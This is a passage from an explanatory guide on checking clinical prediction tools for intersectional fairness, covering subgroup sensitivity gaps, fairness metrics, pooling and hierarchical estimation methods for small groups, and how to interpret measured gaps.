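A tool can give equal results for women and men, and for ethnic groups A and B, but still perform poorly for women in group B. Patients who share values of two or more attributes, such as sex and ethnicity, form an intersectional subgroup.

### Where the idea comes from

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the term intersectionality. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) describes how five Black women sued General Motors over layoffs based on seniority. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs in a later recession. The court would consider race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not a combination of the two. It found no sex discrimination because the company had hired women before 1964, although they were White. It dismissed the race claim and recommended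 joining it to another lawsuit.

In a case against Hughes Helicopters, a court made the opposite mistake. The plaintiff had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, so the court let her use only statistics about Black women. There were too few Black women to show a significant difference.

Crenshaw argues that Black women may face the same discrimination as White women, the same as Black men, both kinds together, or a kind that affects only them. A separate result for Black women can detect any of these, but it can't show what caused the problem or who could have prevented it. For example, if a tool misses many Black women with kidney disease, that result alone doesn't show whether doctors dismissed their symptoms or their clinics did fewer tests.

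Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2022) make the same point about their own metrics in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*. They say that comparing a model's performance across combinations of attributes is not in itself an intersectional analysis in the original sense, which also examines the power relationships behind inequality.

### How single-attribute checks can miss a failure

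Suppose the evaluator tests the kidney tool on 400 people with the disease, 100 in each combination of sex and group:

| Cases found | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 80% |
| Men | 70 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 80% |
| Both sexes | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The tool misses 30% of cases among women in group B and men in group A, but 10% among women in group A and men in group B. Checking one attribute at a time does not reveal this difference, because sensitivity is 80% for women, men, group A and group B.

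In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) name this problem after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to favour one party. It can arise unintentionally. A developer who adjusts a tool until its results match between the sexes and between two ethnic groups has not limited the differences between the four combinations of sex and ethnic group. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data.

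A clinical example comes from Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *FairLogue*, a software toolkit for comparing combinations of attributes. They tested a model that predicts which people with glaucoma will need surgery within six months of diagnosis. The data came from All of Us, an American research programme that makes a point of recruiting underrepresented groups. The model's sensitivity was:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
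|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 66% | 72% | 69% |
| White | 78% | 45% | 61% |

The gap in sensitivity was 8 percentage points by race and 17 by sex, but 33 between the combinations with the highest and lowest sensitivity. White men, the largest of the four groups, had the lowest sensitivity, which an evaluator who checked only marginalised combinations would have missed. Sensitivity was 33 points higher for women than for men among White patients, but 6 points lower among Black patients.

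A larger gap between combinations is unsurprising. Single-attribute results are averages of the results for the combinations, so the largest gap between combinations is always at least as large as the gap for one attribute. Combinations also contain fewer cases, so their results vary more by chance. It is more informative to ask whether the effect of one attribute depends on the other, as the effect of sex seems to depend on race in the glaucoma model.

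### Thirty combinations in intensive care

*Beyond Demographic Balance* (Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly subgroups shrink when attributes are combined. It evaluates a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, using MIMIC-IV, a database of patients from a Boston hospital. Five ethnic categories, two genders and three types of insurance gave 30 combinations. The test data covered 4,400 stays and 494 deaths, but the combinations ranged from 9 to 817 patients, with a median of five deaths per combination.

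The researchers therefore concentrated on the ten combinations with at least 100 patients and five deaths, which together included 419 of the deaths. The results are for a version of the model partly retrained on equal numbers of patients from every combination.

| Ethnic category | Combinations that qualified | Deaths in each | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2 | 5 and 18 | 40% and 94% | 19% and 12% |
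| White | 4 | 41 to 101 | 68% to 78% | 15% to 23% |
| Other | 4 | 24 to 27 | 92% to 100% | 21% to 37% |

Al Noman and colleagues conclude that single-attribute results can hide very different error rates, even in the larger combinations, but their evidence varies in strength. The sharpest contrast is between two groups of Black women. The model identified 17 of the 18 who died among those with Medicare (public insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over), but only two of the five who died among those in the "other" insurance category. Al Noman and colleagues acknowledge that the second figure is imprecise. The ten-point range in sensitivity among White patients is about what chance alone would produce.

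The false positive rates are better evidence. Among Medicare patients in the "other" ethnic category, the rate was 37% for women and 34% for men, compared with 21% and 23% among those with "other" insurance. The difference follows insurance rather than gender, and age may explain much of it. Comparing patients by insurance alone would have revealed some of this difference, because the rate was about 23% for all Medicare patients and 18% for everyone else. Combining attributes also shows that the Medicare gap was about 13 points in the "other" ethnic category but only 5 among White patients, though this difference could also be due to chance.

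### Comparing gaps with randomised groups

In a second study, *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) used FairLogue on two more prediction tasks, again with All of Us data. The first was to predict bleeding within 90 days in 12,850 people taking SSRIs, a common type of antidepressant. The share of people flagged and the false positive rate were similar across groups, but sensitivity varied much more, especially between combinations of race and gender.

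The second task was to predict stroke within two years in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The developers of the original model had already tuned it to reduce differences between groups. The remaining gaps, in percentage points, were:

| | By race | By gender | By both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 13.1 | 1.5 | 13.8 |
| False positive rate | 10.1 | 1.3 | 10.3 |
| Sensitivity | 1.8 | 3.2 | 9.4 |

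FairLogue uses a method from Wastvedt and colleagues to judge whether such gaps are larger than chance would produce. It shuffles the group labels among the patients, which breaks any link between group membership and the model's errors, and recalculates the gap. After many shuffles, it reports the "u-value", the share of shuffles in which the real gap exceeds the shuffled one by more than a chosen tolerance. A low u-value indicates little unfairness.

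In the four-cell kidney example, the real gap is 20 points and a typical shuffled gap is about eight. The real gap would exceed the shuffled one by more than the ten-point tolerance in about two-thirds of shuffles, giving a u-value of about 0.67.

For the stroke model, all the u-values were close to zero at a tolerance of ten points. For the bleeding models, the u-values were zero for false positives but averaged between 0.14 and 0.315 for missed cases. Souligne and Subbian conclude that most of the gaps were comparable to those expected if patients were assigned to groups at random. They suggest that other characteristics, such as patients' illnesses and medicines, may explain the gaps better than race and gender.

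That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the stroke model's sensitivity gap of 9.4 points could never exceed a shuffled gap by more than ten points. The model would pass on that measure however large the study was. The bleeding study also had few cases in some combinations. Of the 3,970 people taking the SSRI citalopram, 481 were Black. If about a quarter of them were men and 5% had a bleed, as in the whole citalopram group, the sensitivity for Black men would depend on about six people.

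FairLogue's version of the test also replaces recorded outcomes with probabilities that a statistical model estimates from patients' other characteristics. It therefore measures whether a gap remains after accounting for those characteristics, which is different from whether the tool misses more people in one group. The glaucoma model had u-values close to zero despite its 33-point gap in sensitivity. According to the toolkit paper, u-values tend towards zero when race and gender are only weakly related to the outcome, so a low value is not definitive evidence of fairness. A low u-value may help researchers look for the cause of a gap, but a patient whose stroke risk is missed is no better off if her other illnesses explain the error.

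The test doesn't always give a reassuring result. Wastvedt and colleagues applied the original version of the test to a model that American hospitals used to identify patients at high risk from COVID-19, with 3,519 patients in six combinations of age and race. Both the average gap and the largest gap had high u-values at a ten-point tolerance, mostly because error rates differed between older and younger patients.

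This version also accounts for the effects of treatment. If doctors successfully treat the patients a tool flags, those patients may never have the predicted outcome, and correct warnings will look like false alarms. The method therefore estimates each group's error rates as if nobody had received the treatment.

### Measuring many combinations at once

Researchers have proposed several ways to set one standard for a large number of combinations. Subgroup fairness, from Kearns and colleagues, weights each group's difference from the overall result by the group's size:

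group's share of the population × |overall share flagged − group's share flagged| ≤ γ

The limit, γ, applies to every group. A version for sensitivity would multiply the group's share of all cases by the difference between its sensitivity and the overall sensitivity. In the four-cell example, each combination has 25% of the cases and a sensitivity ten points from the overall value, so its weighted violation is 2.5 points.

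The weighting keeps chance results in tiny groups from dominating, but it can hide complete failure in a small group. Suppose a group has 1% of the cases and the tool finds none of them, while overall sensitivity is 80%. The weighted violation is 1% × 80, or 0.8 points, which passes if the limit is one point. A group with half the cases would fail if its sensitivity differed from the overall figure by three points. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, but accept that it neglects small groups and is therefore inadequate for correcting intersectional bias. Evaluators who use this measure should also report the unweighted results.

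Differential fairness ignores group size. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) bases it on the 80% rule, an American employment guideline that treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. For every possible result and every pair of combinations i and j, differential fairness requires:

e^(−ε) ≤ probability of the result in i / probability of the result in j ≤ e^ε

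If ε is zero, all combinations have the same probabilities. A ratio of 80% corresponds to an ε of about 0.22. The measure compares decisions, such as the share of people flagged, so it has the same drawback as demographic parity when the disease is more common in one group. An evaluator can avoid this by comparing only people who have the disease. In the four-cell example, the tool misses 30% of cases in two combinations and 10% in the others. The ratio of these rates is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.10.

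This approach would catch the failure in the 1% group, because the ratio of 80% to zero is infinite. But the ratio would also be infinite if a group had only two cases and the tool missed both by chance. Researchers can prevent this by adding imaginary patients to each group. With one imaginary case found and one missed, a sensitivity of 0 out of 2 becomes 1 out of 4, or 25%. With ten of each, it becomes 10 out of 22, or 45%. Němeček and colleagues note that when there are many attributes, the number of imaginary patients added determines the result.

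Multicalibration applies to estimated risks rather than decisions. The idea dates from 2018. As *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) explains, it requires a model to be calibrated in every group on a long list, and the groups can overlap. A common way to achieve it is to correct a finished model step by step:

1. Take patients whose data did not train the model, and sort them into bands by estimated risk.
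2. In each band of each group, compare the average estimate with the share of patients who have the outcome.
3. Find a band where the difference exceeds a set limit, and shift the estimates there by that difference.
4. Check all the groups again, because correcting the estimates for older women also changes the results for women and for older people.
5. Stop when no difference exceeds the limit.

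Suppose the kidney tool estimates a risk of about 8% for some women in group B, but 14% of them have the disease. The correction adds six percentage points to their estimates, which takes them over the 10% threshold, so the service invites them for tests. If these women make up a share p of the patients, a correction of size d reduces the model's mean squared error by p × d², which is 0.0036p here. The error can't fall below zero, so the corrections must eventually stop if each one reduces it by at least a fixed minimum amount.

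Clinical researchers have used this approach for survival models, which predict the time until an event such as death. *In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization* (2025) criticises an existing step-by-step method because it learns its corrections from a relatively small validation dataset. The paper proposes requiring calibration in each group during training, so the model can learn from all the training data.

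A more accurate model still needs these checks. In the simulations in *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026), flexible models such as random forests were often more accurate than a simple linear model but did not necessarily have less bias within subgroups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) points out that the usual measure of multicalibration error can be low for a small group even when the group's estimates are badly wrong, and also reports the calibration error of the worst group without weighting by size. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) notes that multicalibration may overlook any group that is not on its list of subgroups.

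### Choosing which combinations to check

Eight yes-or-no attributes produce 112 groups when combined two at a time and 256 when all eight are combined. Evaluators can shorten the list by choosing combinations for clinical reasons and fixing them before seeing any results. For the kidney tool, older women are an obvious choice, because age and sex both affect muscle mass, and low muscle mass can hide kidney disease. Recent migrants who need an interpreter are another, because their records may be short and omit symptoms. Wastvedt and colleagues note that each extra attribute gives a more detailed picture but leaves fewer patients in each group.

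The other way is to search the data for the worst-served group. Němeček and colleagues counted more than 56 million possible groups in a US census dataset with 12 protected attributes, so checking each one is rarely practical. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding the worst group can be computationally hard even for simple types of group, although ordinary machine learning methods often do it well enough. On census data, however, a slower method from Němeček and colleagues consistently found groups with larger violations than the software from Kearns and colleagues did, so an evaluator using the faster software could wrongly conclude that a model is fair.

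Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, designed a search for clinical risk models that they call an unfairness tree:

1. For each patient characteristic, test whether the difference between predicted and actual risk varies with it. Shuffling the data shows how much variation to expect by chance.
2. Choose the characteristic with the strongest evidence, after correcting for the number tested, and divide the patients at the point where the difference is greatest.
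3. Repeat within each part until no characteristic passes the test or the tree is five levels deep.

In simulations with 1,000 patients and no real differences, the tree gave a false alarm 4.8% of the time. It detected strong miscalibration 94% of the time but was much worse at identifying the causes of weak miscalibration. It was also generally worse at finding interactions between attributes than the individual attributes involved, which is a weakness for an intersectional evaluation.

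Neher and Wolfson then applied the method to six models that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack, using a trial with 30,510 eligible patients. The models ranked patients about equally well overall, with AUROCs of roughly 0.78 to 0.82. Most of the groups the search found were defined by three or more characteristics. For example, one model overestimated risk for a group of 5,993 American patients defined partly by the location of their heart attack. An evaluator using a standard list of demographic groups would probably not have checked this group.

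Any search across groups picks the one with the largest apparent problem, and chance will usually have exaggerated that problem. Kearns and colleagues point out that, in the extreme case, any imperfect model is unfair to the group made up of everyone it got wrong. Neher and Wolfson therefore call the differences they found exploratory. When they checked these differences on patients kept out of the search, many of the patterns reappeared, more reliably in groups of at least 50.

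### Trying to reduce the gaps

Once an evaluator finds a gap between combinations, a developer may want to apply a standard fairness correction. *FairSelect* (Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian, 2026) tested such corrections, individually and together, on the stroke prediction task using seven types of model. Some corrections changed the training data, some changed how the model learned, and others adjusted its finished predictions. The study measured the gaps between combinations of race and gender.

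A single correction reduced the gap in equalised odds in only 22.3% of runs, and on average the gap grew by 7.2 percentage points. Combined corrections reduced the gap in 26.2% of runs, but on average it grew by 16.3 points. The same methods had generally worked on artificial data that the researchers built to contain the specific biases the methods were meant to correct. A developer who doesn't know what is causing a gap therefore has little reason to expect a standard correction to fix it.

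Some runs succeeded. In one, a random forest with two corrections reduced its gap from 6.3 points to 1.4, while its AUROC fell by only about 0.01. But picking the best of many runs has the same weakness as searching for the worst group, because some of the best run's advantage is probably luck. The developer should test the chosen version on new patients and look at each combination's actual results as well as the gap. In the intensive care study, reweighting the training data brought false positive rates close to zero in every ethnic group, but the model identified a median of only about 15% to 45% of the patients who died, depending on the group.

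## Estimating performance in groups too small to measure alone

Even after oversampling, some groups will have only a handful of cases. In the intensive care study by Al Noman and colleagues, measured sensitivity ranged from 33% to 100% across the 30 combinations, and much of that spread is probably chance. Dropping such groups from the report would hide them, so statisticians have developed ways to estimate their results using other data.

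### Partial pooling with six cases

The kidney tool flagged four of the six people with the disease in one small group, a sensitivity of 67% with an interval from 30% to 90%. Suppose this group is a small language community. Partial pooling combines its own data with information from other groups, and the simplest version is the beta-binomial calculation. The evaluator starts with a prior, which is a statement of what the other groups suggest. If their sensitivity is about 80% and the evaluator gives this the weight of 20 cases, the effect is the same as adding 16 imaginary flagged cases and four imaginary missed ones:

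(16 + 4) / (20 + 6) = 20/26 = 77%

If the prior is right, the true sensitivity has a 95% probability of lying between 59% and 91% (the 95% credible interval). This interval is about half as wide as the original, but most of the extra precision comes from data on people outside the group.

The weight is larger when sensitivity varies less between groups. If the groups' true sensitivities have mean m and standard deviation s, the weight is m(1 − m)/s² − 1. With a mean of 80%, a standard deviation of about nine percentage points gives a weight of 20, and a standard deviation of four points gives a weight of 99.

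The method can hide a serious failure. Suppose the tool's true sensitivity in this community is 50%. On average it would flag three of the six cases, giving an expected combined estimate of 19/26, or 73%, so a gap of 30 percentage points would look like a gap of 7. Even if the tool missed all six cases, the estimate would be 62%. This is because, under this prior, only about one group in 450 has a sensitivity below 50%, and six patients are too few to outweigh that assumption.

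Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), whose pooling method *SureMap* is described below, warn that pooled estimates are biased towards less disparity and can make a system look fairer than it is. Pooling reduces the average error across many groups because most of them resemble one another, but its estimates may be least accurate for the group that the tool serves worst.

An evaluator can guard against this by reporting the raw result next to the pooled one and repeating the calculation with different priors:

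| Sensitivity in the other groups | Weight | Estimate with 4 of 6 flagged | Expected estimate if the truth is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 cases | 73% | 64% |
| 80% | 20 cases | 77% | 73% |
| 80% | 100 cases | 79% | 78% |
| 60% | 20 cases | 62% | 58% |

The prior in the last row uses data only from other people who need an interpreter, and the tool finds 60% of cases in that group. The probability that the tool meets the health service's 70% minimum in the community is 81% with the second prior and 19% with the last, although both estimates use the same six patients.

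As with merging groups, the evaluator should choose which groups to borrow from on clinical grounds, before seeing the results. Here the last prior is easier to defend, because the community's members also need interpreters. If a reasonable change of prior reverses the conclusion, the data are too weak to settle the question.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes using standard tests for large groups and Bayesian credible intervals for small intersectional ones, where the usual formulas may be unreliable. It applies these methods to differences in the share of people selected, but the same reasoning holds for sensitivity.

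### Borrowing along each attribute

For a combination such as older women in group B, the evaluator can borrow from other women, other older people and other members of group B. Hierarchical regression does this by splitting each combination's result into parts:

log-odds of a flag = overall level + age effect + sex effect + ethnicity effect + deviation for this combination

When only people with the disease are in the analysis, the chance of a flag is the sensitivity. The main effects of age, sex and ethnicity draw on everyone in the data. The deviation allows a combination to differ from what its attributes predict, but the method shrinks it towards zero when there are few cases. For a simple version of the model, the share of the observed deviation that remains is

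R = σ_u² / (σ_u² + σ_e²/n)

where σ_u² is the variance between combinations, σ_e² is the variance between people within a combination and n is the number of cases.

In the four-cell example from the previous section, sensitivity was 90% in two combinations and 70% in the other two, and the main effects predict 80% in all four. If we use percentages instead of log-odds for simplicity, σ_u² is 0.01 and σ_e² is 0.15. With 100 cases in each combination, R is 0.87 and the estimates are 89% and 71%. With ten cases in each, R is 0.40 and the estimates are 84% and 76%, so the 20-point gap shrinks to eight points. In small samples, hierarchical regression can remove much of the pattern that an intersectional evaluation is meant to detect.

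*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses a related method. Its regression includes an indicator for every attribute and every combination, and can also include clinical characteristics such as the number of earlier hospital visits. A penalty (the lasso) pushes the coefficients towards zero. With no penalty, the method returns each group's raw result, and with a very large penalty it gives every group the same estimate. Cross-validation chooses a value in between by testing each setting on data held out from the fitting.

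The researchers tested it on a model that predicts which American patients with diabetes will return to hospital within 30 days. They treated the results from 73,988 admissions as the truth, and drew 20 samples of 5,000 to see how closely each method's estimates matched those results. Combining four racial and ethnic categories, four age bands and two sexes gave 32 groups. One sample had 620 women aged 80 or over, but only six of them were Hispanic.

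Structured regression was substantially more accurate than the raw results, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Two simpler methods that shrink every group's estimate towards a common average did about as well, but structured regression has established ways to calculate confidence intervals. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

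The approach can also test whether a gap for, say, Black women is larger than the separate effects of race and sex would predict. In the diabetes data, such tests detected no variation between groups in the share of readmissions that the model missed. Herlihy and colleagues attribute this to small samples and do not treat it as evidence of equal performance. In speech recognition data, they found an interaction between race and gender when they treated 4,282 recordings as independent, but no clear evidence of one after averaging the recordings for each of the 105 speakers. An evaluator could make the same mistake by treating several hospital visits by one patient as independent.

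### Modelling the scores themselves

In *Model-based metrics*, Miller, Gatys and colleagues (2021) fit an evaluation model, a second model that describes the risk scores the clinical model gives to people with and without the outcome in each group. They then simulate many scores from the evaluation model and use them to calculate sensitivity, AUROC or any other score-based metric.

Their first test used five million simulated people, so the true results were known. The simulated people's characteristics matched American survey data. They created six artificial sets of risk scores and drew samples of 1,000 to 10,000 people. For every set, at least one evaluation model was more accurate on average than the raw results. The second test used 96,229 hospital admissions of patients with diabetes. In both tests, the gains were largest in small groups.

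A poorly chosen evaluation model can give less accurate estimates than using no model. When the scores depended on combinations of characteristics but the evaluation model included only main effects, its AUROC estimates were much less accurate than the raw ones, even for some of the larger groups. Testing the model on scores that were not used to fit it revealed the problem. Miller and colleagues therefore recommend using the raw result if an evaluation model fails this check.

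Herlihy and colleagues tested model-based metrics on records from the same diabetes database. They found that the method was less accurate than structured regression and produced intervals that were too narrow. The two studies predicted different outcomes with different models, so the result doesn't show which method is better in general. Miller and colleagues also note that pooling makes the groups' estimates depend on one another, which complicates estimating the gap between groups.

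### MAIHDA

Epidemiologists use a form of hierarchical regression called MAIHDA, short for multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy. It treats each combination of attributes as a social context, much as other studies treat a school or neighbourhood. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, set out the procedure:

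1. Fit a model with no main effects and calculate what share of all the variation between people lies between combinations. This share is the variance partition coefficient (VPC).
2. Add the main effects of the attributes and see how much of the variation between combinations they explain. What remains is due to interactions.
3. Estimate each combination's result from its main effects and its shrunken deviation.

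The example has 33,000 simulated people in 384 combinations, 37 of which contain fewer than ten people. The outcome is HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar. The raw averages ranged from 23.5 to 53.8 mmol/mol, and shrinkage narrowed the range to 34.2–48.1. An ordinary regression with every interaction would have 384 coefficients, while MAIHDA has 13 and a variance.

Evans and colleagues advise checking whether all the very small combinations belong to one minority. If they do, shrinkage will pull that minority's estimates more strongly than other groups' towards the values the main effects predict.

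*Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes* (Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer, 2022) compared MAIHDA with six other methods for estimating how common an outcome is in each of 192 combinations. It ran 1,000 simulations of each scenario, with samples of 2,000 to 200,000 people. In the smaller samples, MAIHDA was the most accurate of the seven methods, but it was no better than a regression with main effects alone. With 5,000 people, or 26 per combination on average, MAIHDA shrank each combination's deviation from the main effects so much that the two gave similar estimates. With 50,000 people, or about 260 per combination, MAIHDA was more accurate than the main-effects regression.

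The simulated outcomes affected 3% or 15% of people on average, and 15% is similar to a rate of missed cases. With about 26 cases per combination, MAIHDA is therefore unlikely to show an evaluator much that the main effects don't. In further simulations where half of people had the outcome, MAIHDA sometimes performed better than main effects even in small samples.

The choice of method can matter a lot with real data. Mahendran and colleagues also estimated how common high blood pressure was in 60 combinations, using a survey of 9,576 Americans. For Black men aged 60 or over with incomes above the poverty line, the estimate was 76.5% with main effects and 65.3% with MAIHDA. Nobody knows the true figure, so the example doesn't show which estimate was closer.

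Researchers disagree about what MAIHDA results can show about intersectional disadvantage. *Understanding unequal ageing* reports that Lizotte and colleagues raised concerns, which Evans and colleagues called unfounded. *Comparing the efficacy of fixed effect and MAIHDA models in predicting outcomes* (2024) cites simulations by Lizotte's group in which MAIHDA and conventional regression were both highly accurate with 100,000 people. The case for MAIHDA is therefore strongest when few people share each combination of characteristics.

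Health researchers now use MAIHDA widely. In *Understanding intersectional inequality in access to primary care providers*, 23.2% of the variation in whether people had a primary care provider was between combinations of characteristics. Age explained 48.4% of this between-combination variation, immigration status 17.8% and gender 5.0%. *Intersectional inequality in general and central obesity* applies the method to UK Biobank participants grouped by sex, ethnicity, age and deprivation. *Intersectional relationships between age, sex, ethnicity, nationality and experience of racism* compares different ways of categorising ethnicity in the UK.

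These studies describe people's health, access to care and experiences. An evaluator of an AI tool can analyse people with the disease and use "missed by the tool" as the outcome. A low VPC would not show that the tool is fair. In the four-cell example, the tool misses three times as many cases in two combinations as in the other two, yet only about 6% of the variation (0.01 of 0.16) lies between combinations.

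### Using records without a known outcome

A health service may have thousands of records from a group but know the true outcome for only a few of its members. For each group, the method in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) uses the people with known outcomes to estimate how the chance of disease varies with the model's score and other characteristics. It then estimates that chance for the rest of the group and calculates the metric from the estimates.

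The method was applied to a model that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries, using 872 patients with known outcomes and another 28,766 records without them. Compared with using the 872 patients alone, it reduced the variance of the estimated gap in sensitivity between White and non-White patients by at least 43.5%, but the interval for the gap still included zero.

The same study includes simulations of an older method that assumes scores follow a particular mathematical form. When the simulated scores did not follow that form, the method substantially underestimated the gap in sensitivity, and its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time. With 1,000 known outcomes instead of 400, the intervals contained the true gap less than 40% of the time, because the extra data made them narrower around the wrong answer.

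The new method avoids that assumption but still needs known outcomes from a random sample of each group. In a simulation where the smallest group numbered about 40, its intervals missed the true value too often, as did those of the other methods. It therefore suits groups of moderate size better than a community with six cases. If the people with known outcomes are volunteers, the evaluator also has to correct for how they differ from the rest of the group.

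### Pooling across hospitals

Hospitals that use the same tool can also pool their results. In federated evaluation, each site runs the tool on its own patients and shares only summary results, such as the number of cases and the number flagged in each group, while patient records stay at the site.

SureMap, the method from Khodak and colleagues, can work this way. Each site sends each group's size and average result, and an estimate of how much results vary between people. The method uses all the sites' figures to set a prior with effects for each attribute and combination of attributes, then updates it with each site's own data.

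The researchers tested this version on an income-prediction model trained on Californian census data and evaluated in 50 other US states and territories. With a tenth of the data, SureMap typically halved the error of the raw estimates and improved them in all but two places. It also helped when there was data from only two sites. A single-site version worked well on hospital records of patients with diabetes, but the multi-site version was tested on census and speech data, so its value across hospitals is unproven.

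Sharing totals leaves some privacy risk, since very small counts can still identify someone. One precaution is to send small counts only to a trusted coordinator, who publishes combined figures. Khodak and colleagues leave privacy protections to future work.

The same label can also describe different people at different sites, which is a harder problem. One example is the broad "Asian" category, which *The Unheeded Layers of Health Inequity* criticises. Suppose most "Asian" patients at one hospital are Chinese, and the tool finds 90% of their cases. At a second hospital most are Bangladeshi, and the tool finds three of six cases. If the second hospital borrows the first hospital's result and counts it as 20 extra cases, its estimate rises from 50% to 21/26, or 81%.

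Before pooling data, each site should share the exact wording of its categories, who assigned people to them, and its most detailed breakdown. Sites should also compare how they define the outcome, because one may define kidney disease by blood tests and another by recorded diagnoses. If the definitions can't be reconciled, it is better to report each site's results separately, even with wide intervals, than to give a precise average of unlike groups.

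### What synthetic patients can test

Synthetic patients, which are computer-generated records, are useful for testing an evaluation method because whoever creates them knows the right answer. Roy and colleagues built a synthetic benchmark with known gaps between groups and then broke their audit's assumptions one at a time. They point out that an audit can find no gap because none exists, because it examined the wrong features or because the group was too small, and that the output looks the same in all three cases. They also state that their results are not evidence about gaps in any real clinical population.

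Herlihy and colleagues used partly synthetic data in a similar way. In one experiment, the model's results depended only on how many diagnoses patients had, yet a statistical test indicated an interaction between age and race. This kind of false finding is hard to recognise in real data.

Developers can also use synthetic records to see how a tool handles unusual inputs. For the kidney tool, they could lower the creatinine values in some records to imitate people with little muscle and see how many flags disappear. This test could reveal a weakness worth investigating, but the number of lost flags would depend on how realistic the changes were.

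Synthetic patients can't supply evidence about people nobody has observed. Suppose a developer generates 10,000 synthetic cases from the six real ones in the language community, and the tool flags two-thirds of the synthetic cases. The calculated interval would be 66% to 68%, but the evidence would still come from six people, which supports only an interval of 30% to 90%. If the generator was also trained on data from other groups, this would be a form of pooling, with the same tendency to hide differences. If it had no data on the community, its records would reflect only the developer's assumptions about how the disease appears there.

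### When no statistic is possible

For some groups, every estimate will depend mostly on the prior. An evaluator can still look for ways the tool fails these groups, starting with a review of each case. Clinicians read the full records of the four people the tool flagged and the two it missed, and compare them with what the tool received. Suppose one of the missed patients scored 8%, below the 10% threshold, and her doctor had seen her without an interpreter and recorded no symptoms. If adding the symptoms she later described raises her score to 14%, the reviewers have found a plausible cause of the miss.

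Two missed cases are too few to show how often this happens. But the evaluator can count how many community members had appointments without an interpreter, because that doesn't require knowing who has kidney disease. Reviewing the flagged cases also matters, because the same gap in the notes might appear there without causing a miss.

Interviews can uncover problems that don't appear in records. People who didn't come for tests may say that they couldn't read the letter, feared a bill or had no way to reach the clinic. A single well-documented account may be enough reason to translate the letter. But an error rate can't be estimated from one account, and people who agree to an interview may have had less trouble with the service than those who don't.

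The service can also collect better data. It could offer kidney tests to every registered member of the community for two years, whatever their score, and agree beforehand with community representatives on how to use the results. Pooled estimates can help the service decide where to begin. Miller and colleagues suggest using theirs to highlight groups that need more data, and *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* presents its subgroup tests as a way to prioritise investigations, not as proof that a model is biased or unsafe.

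Until those data exist, the report should say plainly that performance is unknown. *One Size Fits None* (2025) argues that even a biased model may benefit patients if it comes with clear warnings and a transparent evaluation, especially where doctors have no other decision support. For the language community, the entry might read:

> We do not know how well the tool works for this community. Six community members in the test sample had kidney disease, and the tool flagged four of them. Estimates of the share of cases it flags range from 62% to 79%, depending mainly on which other groups' data we borrow. Clinicians reviewed all six cases and found that one missed patient had seen a doctor without an interpreter. We will offer kidney tests to all registered members of the community for the next two years, whatever their score.

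## Working out what a measured gap means

Where a group has enough cases, the evaluator may find a gap too large for chance to explain. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, by Pfohl and colleagues, argues that such a gap can appear even when the developer has no mistake to correct, because even the best possible model, tested on representative data, will generally perform unequally across groups whose risks differ.

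### A gap in a perfect tool

The best possible model, which statisticians call Bayes-optimal, gives each patient a risk equal to the exact share of people with the same recorded information who have the outcome. Suppose diabetes is the only useful fact in the health record, and the kidney tool assigns the exact risks of 5% to people without diabetes and 30% to people with it. At the 10% threshold, it flags everyone with diabetes and nobody else.

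| Per 1,000 people | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Without diabetes (5% risk) | 800 | 400 |
| With diabetes (30% risk) | 200 | 600 |
| Cases missed | 40 | 20 |
| Cases found | 60 | 180 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% |
| Specificity | 84% | 48% |

The tool misses 40% of the cases in group A and 10% in group B. No tool could do better with the same information, because nothing in the records separates group A's 40 missed cases from 760 people without diabetes.

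The health service could close the gap by inviting everyone in group A for testing. This would find the 40 missed cases but lead to 760 needless tests, or 19 for each case found, when the service had set its threshold on a limit of nine. It could also close the gap by no longer flagging 200 of the people with diabetes in group B, but that would lower sensitivity there to 60% without helping anyone.

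The proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues concern groups with different prevalence, but a gap can also arise between groups with the same prevalence. If everybody in a third group had a risk of exactly 10%, its prevalence would be the same as group A's, but the tool would flag everyone in it, so sensitivity would be 100% and specificity zero.

Pfohl and colleagues assume that accurate prediction for every group helps achieve fairness. They consider this justified when people at higher risk gain more from treatment and there is enough treatment for everyone who qualifies. The assumption is reasonable for a blood test but weaker for a programme with few places.

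### Four ways in which groups can differ

The paper describes four simple ways the data for two groups can differ. Here, X is the recorded information about a patient, Y is the outcome, A is the group and P(Y | X) is the probability of the outcome given that information. The clinical examples are illustrations and don't come from the paper.

- **Covariate shift.** The groups have different characteristics, but people with the same characteristics have the same risk: P(X | A) differs between groups, while P(Y | X, A) = P(Y | X). The diabetes example is of this kind.
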